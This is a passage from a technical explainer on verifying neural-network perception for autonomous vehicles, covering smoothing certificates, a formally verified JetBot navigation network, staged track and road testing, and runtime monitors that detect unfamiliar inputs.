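Even the verification competition has not fully solved the problem of rounding. Ladner and colleagues fix the version of the software that checks counterexamples so anyone can reproduce the results, but they acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary could still pass the check on one system and fail it on another. A carmaker can also fix its hardware and software versions, but it has to repeat the check whenever either changes.

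The network a verifier can handle may also differ from the one engineers would prefer. For the color version of the braking benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original 1.73-million-parameter distance estimator with a simpler type of network. In a comparison limited to ten hours of computing, the method verified 120 cells with a simple network of 98,000 parameters and ten with the original, but the original's average distance error was 0.17 meters, compared with 0.38 meters for the simple one. A carmaker that deployed the more accurate network could not use the simple network's certificates.

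The proof also depends on the software that prepares the images. Durand and colleagues, for instance, assume that the lens distortion is known, so they can work with corrected images. If the car corrects the distortion differently, or shrinks the image by another method, the network receives pixels that the proof did not cover. Engineers can detect this by running the same raw image through the software used for the proof and the software in the car, then comparing the results.

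Finally, the car's computer has to respond on time. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 meters during a 100-millisecond delay. The braking proofs also assume 20 commands a second, so they no longer apply if the computer skips some. If commands are late, or score differences are larger than the certificates allow, developers should reconsider the choice of network or computer.

### Camera motion smoothing on a robot arm

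Physical experiments add real light, lenses and motors. Hu and colleagues included one when they introduced camera motion smoothing in 2022. The method works like randomized smoothing, but it replaces the noisy copies of an image with pictures from random camera positions near the original position.

If the positions vary along the viewing direction with a standard deviation σ of 10 cm, the earlier formula σ·Φ⁻¹(p) gives the distance over which the label cannot change. A certificate for 10 cm therefore requires at least 84% of the random positions to produce the winning label.

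In the simulated MetaRoom scenes, the method certified 98 of 120 test images (81.7%) for camera movements of up to 10 cm forward or back. Each certificate used 1,000 random camera positions and has 99% confidence, so on average about one of the 98 could be false. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that such false certificates make probabilistic guarantees insufficient for safety-critical uses. For the larger of the two networks tested, adding images from moved cameras to the training data raised the certified share from 55.8% to 81.7%.

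Hu and colleagues also report that the method was effective with a camera on a real robot arm. This is evidence that smoothing can help outside a simulator, but an arm can move its camera to several positions while the scene stays still. A car would have to generate the other views from a three-dimensional model of a street in which people and vehicles are moving. In the simulator, a dense point cloud of the whole room supplied those views. The pixel-wise smoothing that Hu and colleagues presented in 2024 needs fewer views because it adds the random variation to the pixels instead.

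### A small vehicle on a Lego track

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues at Maynooth University in Ireland trained a network to find the center of the path for a small wheeled robot called JetBot. They placed the robot at different points on a track built from Lego road plates, took 385 pictures with its camera and labeled the center of the path in each one. To make verification easier, they reduced the pictures to 112 by 112 grayscale pixels and used a network with only about 234,000 parameters.

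The specification required the predicted point to stay almost the same when every pixel changed slightly. The researchers trained one network normally and another with an extra penalty for violating this requirement. The penalty greatly improved the second network's results on attacked images.

No tool proved the specification for either network. Alpha-beta-CROWN did not suit a network that outputs coordinates unless the researchers modified the tool. Another verifier returned "unknown", and three others stopped with errors, two of them because they did not support parts of the network. A sixth tool, NNV, computed limits on the predicted point for one picture:

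| Change per pixel | Training | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Normal | 9 to 107 | 19 to 97 |
| 0.001 | With penalty | 8 to 107 | 15 to 97 |
| 0.01 | Either | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a brightness step, too small to appear in a stored picture. Even for a change this small, the limits allow the center of the path to be almost anywhere in the image.

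Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but it could equally mean that the limits are loose. Running an attack program on the same picture would help show which explanation is right. The paper reports no driving test, so it doesn't show how well the robot would follow the track.

The study is more useful as a record of practical obstacles. According to the study, max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighboring values, and tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU, cause problems for many verifiers. A team that wants certificates should therefore test whether its verifier can handle a network design before collecting data and training the network.

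### What a closed track adds

A small robot can reveal problems with cameras, cables and timing at little risk, but it can't confirm a proof about a car's braking because its weight and tires are too different. A full-size car can confirm the proof on a closed track, where engineers can brake on wet and dry surfaces, measure how long the steering takes to respond, and stage rare events with dummies.

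They should also compare the car's recorded movements with the limits from the closed-loop proof. If the proof limits the car's distance from the obstacle to between 12 and 14 meters after two seconds and the car is at 11 meters, the vehicle model or the camera model is wrong, even if the car stops in time. They should then correct the model, because the car might have less room to stop from a different starting state.

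Real sensors can also fail in ways that a simulator does not include. Bukhari and colleagues cite a 2020 case study in which Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues examined a neural-network racing car and identified sensor faults in real environments as a limitation.

Passenger monitoring can be tested in a parked prototype, the equivalent of a closed track. Volunteers of different sizes can sit inside in direct sunlight, at night and under blankets, with dummies representing infants. Engineers would revise the perturbation set if, for example, sunlight through a glass roof produced images that no combination of lamp and sun in their formula could match.

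### Limited road use

The last stage is to drive on a few approved roads, at low speed and with a trained safety driver. Engineers can then measure how often the car leaves its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work). If 300 independent drives stay within the domain, engineers can be 95% confident that at most 1% of similar drives would leave it.

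A passenger detector can run in ordinary cars without controlling anything. The car records how often the network disagrees with the seat sensor or the belt buckle, and engineers investigate the disagreements. This method misses cases where the network and the sensor are both wrong, such as an infant who is too light for the seat sensor and hidden from the camera.

Engineers should stop the trial after any failure under conditions that a certificate covers, and resume only when they can explain it. They should also return to an earlier stage of testing if the car leaves its intended operating conditions more often than the safety case assumes.

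### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

The car also has to detect when it leaves the verified conditions. It can't do this by checking whether each new image lies in a verified set, because a picture of another street will almost never be within two brightness steps of a recorded one. In fog, the car has no clear picture of the same scene to compare against.

One solution is to measure the disturbance directly. If certificates cover fog down to a visibility of 100 meters, a sensor can warn the car when visibility drops below that. For camera angles, *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* cites a 2026 method that uses a camera's images to compute guaranteed limits on its position and angle. If the certificates cover tilts of up to 1 degree and the computed limits are 0.4 and 0.9 degrees, the tilt is within the certified range. If the limits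 are 0.7 and 1.3 degrees, it may be outside that range.

Other monitors, like the one in the Audi study, warn the car when the network's internal values leave the ranges recorded on the training images. Tiny changes in light can trigger such a monitor even when nothing unusual is happening. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) therefore widens the ranges with bound propagation. If a value lies between 0.2 and 0.9 on the training images, and changing those images by up to a chosen amount could move it anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0, the monitor stores the wider range. It then provably never warns about an input that differs from a training image by no more than that amount.

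On a laboratory race track, this reduced false warnings from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At 30 images a second, it would give a false warning every 27 seconds on average, instead of every five. That is still far too many for a car that slows down at each one, and Cheng describes the evaluation as preliminary.

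The guarantee also applies only when the monitor issues a warning. A warning proves that no training image is close to the new one, but an unfamiliar image can produce internal values that all lie within their ranges and so trigger no warning. Widening the ranges makes this more likely. Cheng found that some monitors with no false warnings hardly ever issued a warning. Engineers therefore have to measure both how many staged hazards a monitor misses and how many false warnings it gives.

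When something changes later, the work restarts at the earliest stage the change affects. Moving to another city requires recording new images and measuring the calibration errors again, while a different chip requires new hardware tests. A retrained network has to start again with verification and simulation.
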